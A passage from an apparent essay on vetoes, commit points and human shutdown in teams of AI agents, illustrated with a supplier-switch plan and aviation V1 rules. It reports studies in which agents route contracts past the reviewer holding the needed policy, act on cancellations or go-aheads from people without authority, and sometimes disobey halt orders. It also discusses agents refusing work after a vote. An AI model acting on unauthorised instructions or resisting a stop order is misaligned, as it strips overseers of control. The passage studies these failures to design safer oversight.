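| 2 | 94% | Almost all | 21% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost all | 73% | Almost none |

Requiring two refusals to stop a plan is clearly better when every agent can see the problem, but when only one agent has the evidence, it usually can't stop the plan alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are bad for a reason that only one agent can see. Letting a single refusal stop a plan would prevent about 26 more bad plans than requiring two, but would also stop about 259 more sound ones. A single veto is therefore better if a bad plan does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless abort, which seems likely when the plan involves an irreversible deposit and a possible link to forced labour.

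A company can keep the single veto and still lose fewer sound plans if the coordinator asks for the evidence behind each refusal. If this corrected three-quarters of the mistaken refusals, 90 per cent of sound plans would go ahead. Quorum rules suit reviewers who only give advice, not participants whose work the plan needs.

### When the agents share a model

Agents tend to make the same mistakes, even when they run on different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

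Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *φ* at 0.39, nine models provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that above 2.6.

To see roughly how this affects a veto, suppose that all 20 agents share one judgement in 39 per cent of plans and judge independently in the rest. Suppose also that one refusal stops the plan and that every agent can see any problem with it.

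| How the agents judge | Sound plans that go ahead | Bad plans that someone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 67% | Almost all |
| With one shared judgement in 39% of plans | 79% | 84% |
| Always with one shared judgement | 98% | 59% |

Shared errors therefore make unanimity easier to reach and less informative. If all 20 agents always judge alike, the company pays for 20 agents but gets the protection of one veto. The 39 per cent is only a rough guide, because Kohli measured answers to questions, not refusals, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

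Buying models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Giving copies of a model separate work logs may help somewhat, but *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that a shared transcript explained only part of their tendency to fail together.

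Majority voting can also reject a correct answer that some member of the group gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent scored by the best single model. A company would probably gain more by giving its agents different evidence to check than by adding voters who read the same summary.

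### Many hands

Askell and Carlsmith give a political reason for letting many agents refuse. Illegitimate attempts to seize power have traditionally needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems could remove this check by doing their work. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

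This is a strong argument for letting every agent withhold its own work, but a weaker one for letting one refusal stop everyone, because the historical check required large numbers of people to refuse. The argument also depends on agents deciding independently. Twenty agents running on one model may all refuse or all comply, and whoever controls the model may be able to retrain it.

The same document lists reasons for an agent to doubt its own judgement. It may lack context, have no way to check a claim or consult a colleague, and repeat one mistake across many conversations. Someone may also deceive it to provoke a harmful intervention. If one refusal stops the supplier plan, a competitor could block it by fooling just one agent with a false report about the new supplier. These are good reasons to ask for evidence with each refusal.

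Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that deference would have silenced useful dissenters such as Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this would do no good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that acting alone has mostly turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that an imaginary vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. For a company, the objection is strongest when the dissenter has seen evidence that the others haven't.

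### Replacing the agent that refused

A refusal could stop the whole team or only the agent that refuses. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude can behave like a conscientious objector towards instructions it finds wrong. A conscientious objector takes no part in the action but doesn't normally prevent others from carrying it out. If refusals worked this way, the company could give the import declaration to another agent.

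This is reasonable if the objection concerns only the agent, for instance because its instructions bar it from handling customs documents. But an objection to the forced labour applies whoever files the declaration.

Replacing an agent that refuses can also quickly undo the protection of a veto. Suppose each agent misses a bad plan 41 per cent of the time, independently. If the company asks a second agent whenever the first refuses, the chance that one of them accepts a bad plan rises to 65 per cent. It is 79 per cent with three agents and more than 99 per cent with ten. This is the unilateralist's curse in its original form, because the plan's approval now depends on the most optimistic agent the company can find.

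A better rule would let a refusal end the current attempt for everyone. A named person could then start a new attempt with a different agent, but only after reading the reason for the refusal and passing the evidence to everyone who will vote. The people responsible would still make the final decision, and a program couldn't overrule the objection without their knowledge. The company should also deny a veto to any participant that won't respect the others' refusals. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about a nation that wants to vote on a project but plans to go ahead whatever the result.

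### The reviewer that nobody asked

A veto has no effect if the workflow never reaches its holder. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran teams of agents through simulated office work, using ten models for each task. In one task, a team had to choose a reviewer for a contract, and one reviewer had access to the policy needed to judge it. In 149 of 240 runs, the team sent the contract elsewhere, so the reviewer with the policy was never asked.

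The rate ranged from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra to 92 per cent with Mistral Large 3. Of the changes Ma and colleagues tried, removing time pressure gave the largest combined reduction in misrouting and the largest improvement in detecting the contract's main problem. Later steps stopped most of the failures, and a failure got through approval in only 6 of the 240 runs. The supplier plan might not have such steps, since the bank won't check the company's labour policy.

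Reviewers also need some independence from whoever wants the plan to go ahead. In another task, someone wrongly blamed an outside vendor for an incident. Reviewers repeated the accusation in 1.7 per cent of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20 per cent when it came from a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer evidence records when the vice-president made the accusation. A smaller test of 48 runs examined the title and the power separately. Errors were 25 percentage points more common with the power, though that difference could be chance, and the title alone didn't increase them.

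After a repair to the contract workflow, the misrouting did not occur in any of 20 new runs, all with one model. A commit protocol can prevent it more directly. The company lists the required voters before the agents start work, and the coordinator aborts if any of their votes is missing, so a team can't skip the reviewer to save time.

### Who may lift a refusal

After an agent refuses, the coordinator has to know who may revive the plan. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied a similar problem in simulated workplace chats. An assistant promised a colleague that it would do something once a condition held, such as booking a room when the agenda was final, and someone then told it not to. Under their rule, only three kinds of people may release the assistant from its promise: the colleague who received it, anyone that colleague names, and anyone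 the company's policy authorises. A manager may not do so on rank alone.

Without a stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs after another colleague directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent, mostly without asking anyone. Some of this was ordinary failure to act, since they also dropped 31 and 17 per cent, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite problem, carrying out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the person it was made to had cancelled it.

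In the test most relevant to a veto, that person cancelled and a bystander then said to go ahead. Five of the six models acted on the bystander's word in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent. A message from the second agent could likewise restart the supplier plan after the third had stopped it.

Wei and colleagues reduced these errors by giving each model a written policy and a ledger for recording its promises. GPT-6 Luna handled 49 per cent of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83 per cent with both. The ledger alone worked badly because the models recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to cancel in 42 to 85 per cent of runs. In a commit protocol, the coordinator can keep the ledger itself and check the sender's identity in code.

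Stopping a plan can require less standing than restarting it. Before the commit, a wrong stop usually only delays the plan, so the coordinator could accept a temporary pause from anyone on the team and then ask someone with standing to confirm it. A wrong restart could send the deposit, so the coordinator should check standing before it continues.

### Why vetoes should end at the point of no return

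The case for ending vetoes when the coordinator records the commit rests on five premises:

1. Before that moment, a refusal can stop every part of the plan. This holds if the agents have staged their irreversible actions.
2. After it, a refusal may stop only some parts, even on a perfect network.
3. Half a plan is usually worse than all of it or none, though not always.
4. Agents have a fair chance to find their objections before they vote. This is the weakest premise, since it depends on how the company orders the work and on whether the facts then change.
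5. Participants need to rely on the decision. The second agent can't sensibly pay a non-refundable deposit if the first can still call off the plan.

If these premises hold, no participant should be able to stop the whole plan after the commit. But this doesn't imply that each agent must then carry out its own part regardless of what it has learned.

Pilots have a similar limit, a take-off speed called V1. The US regulations, in eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, define it as the highest speed at which a pilot must take the first action to stop the aircraft within the distance allowed. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can complete the take-off as required after an engine failure.

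An agent's deadline for refusing has to fall before the commit, just as a pilot has to decide to abort a takeoff before reaching V1, the speed by which the pilot must begin stopping. Flight Safety Foundation (2011) points out that the regulator had replaced the definition of V1 as the "decision speed" 13 years earlier, though many people still use it.

V1 works because stopping is safe up to that limit and continuing is safe after it. A plan has the same property if it has a single pivot followed only by steps that are certain to succeed if repeated. A plan with two irreversible actions that may each fail has a period when neither stopping nor continuing is safe, wherever the veto deadline is set.

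*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) reports that stops above V1 are rare but can end in serious accidents. They can also happen by mistake. *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* (Masson) cites a case at London Gatwick in June 2024, when a first officer reduced the thrust on hearing the automatic V1 call. The aircraft had a brake fire and stopped with about 700 metres of runway left.

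But sometimes a late stop is right. In March 2017, a captain at Ypsilanti, Michigan, tried to lift an airliner's nose, but it wouldn't rise. The captain called "abort" seconds after the aircraft had reached its decision speed of 158 miles per hour. *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), a statement from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, says that the aircraft left the runway at about 115 miles per hour and travelled 950 feet across a safety area. Continuing would not have been safe at any point, because a jammed part had made the aircraft unable to take off.

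The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* credits the captain's decision, the safety area and the discipline of the other pilot, a check airman who followed procedure after the captain's call. Flight Safety Australia's *At the sharp end* quotes the investigators as saying the results could have been catastrophic if the check airman had taken control. For a team of agents, this suggests a late stop needs one participant with the authority to order it, others who don't countermand it, and a safe state to end in.

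### Grave harm discovered after the vote

Suppose the first two agents have cancelled the contract and paid the deposit when the third finds strong evidence of forced labour. Its veto has ended, but it can still decline to file the declaration. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence is right, *H* the harm of finishing the plan if it is, and *L* the loss from leaving the plan half done. Considering only these, the agent should decline if

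*qH* > *L*.

If the agent is 60 per cent sure and a half-done plan costs the company 240,000 euros, the harm would have to exceed 400,000 euros to justify refusing. Before the vote, when refusing might cost only 1,000 euros in lost time, the threshold would have been about 1,700 euros. Nobody can put an exact price on forced labour, and the company shouldn't count only its own losses. But the comparison shows why the same evidence may justify refusing at 10:00 but not at 10:30, and why some harms are serious enough to justify refusing at any time.

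Instructions to pilots similarly become less definite as the aircraft gains speed during takeoff. According to Flight Safety Foundation, one airline's handbook says to stop for an engine fire warning below 80 knots, but guidance on stopping above V1, the takeoff decision speed, leaves much to the pilot's judgement.

An agent in this position should report its evidence before the deadline for its own part, if there is time. The supervisor might find an ending that the agent can't, such as leaving the truck in the yard while someone checks the factory. The agent shouldn't try to reverse the other agents' work by itself, since it may not know what they have done. A company should also expect some refusals of this kind. A plan has a design fault if it depends on a model doing something after a yes vote that the model won't do under any instructions.

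### A human stop that never expires

People may also need to stop AI systems long after any agent's veto has ended. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to resist such a stop by lying or sabotage. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that users should always be able to gracefully shut down an agent and any agents it has started, and that none of these agents should be able to interfere.

A supervisor can keep the power to shut agents down indefinitely, even after the deadline for vetoes, because a shutdown only prevents further actions. Unlike a veto used in time, which guarantees that no part of the plan takes effect, a shutdown may leave the plan half done. The supervisor's control should therefore show what would remain after a stop at that moment, for example "deposit paid, old contract still running".

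In OpenAI's example, someone turns off an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations. The agent should already have prepared a fallback, such as a script that warns the two recipients that the meeting may not happen. A fallback for the supplier plan could notify the supervisor and ask the new supplier to hold the deposit. OpenAI acknowledged that preparing a fallback gets harder as plans grow more complex, and that a shutdown during a life-threatening emergency might do more harm than good.

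A human stop should reach even a program that finishes the plan after the commit, such as the one that keeps sending the cancellation letter until the old supplier confirms it. Otherwise nobody could stop that program if the supervisor discovered that the stored letter was wrong. This case is difficult because stopping the program may leave the plan incomplete, with the payment made but the cancellation unconfirmed. Someone can then read the letter and restart only that program.

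OpenAI also suggested that the company running the agent and the operator of the data centre should both be able to turn the agent off, in case the user can't or won't. The operator would know almost nothing about the plan. Shutting down its machines could also stop the fallback, so the company should run the fallback outside that data centre. Munirathinam's experiments showed that agents don't always obey an order to halt, so the software around them must also be able to cut off their access to the bank.

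Stopping a plan partway does less damage if every stage leaves the company in a tolerable state. Ordering the irreversible actions by their likely loss therefore also makes it safer for a human to stop the plan, but some plans have no tolerable halfway state.

Shortening the gap between the irreversible actions also helps, but a person can't react within one second. The company can put the waiting time before the commit instead. The coordinator could show the supervisor the agreed plan at 10:00, accept objections from every veto holder until 10:30, and then record the commit and release both actions as quickly as possible. This gives people half an hour to stop the plan without leaving it half done. It doesn't help if the evidence appears after 10:30.
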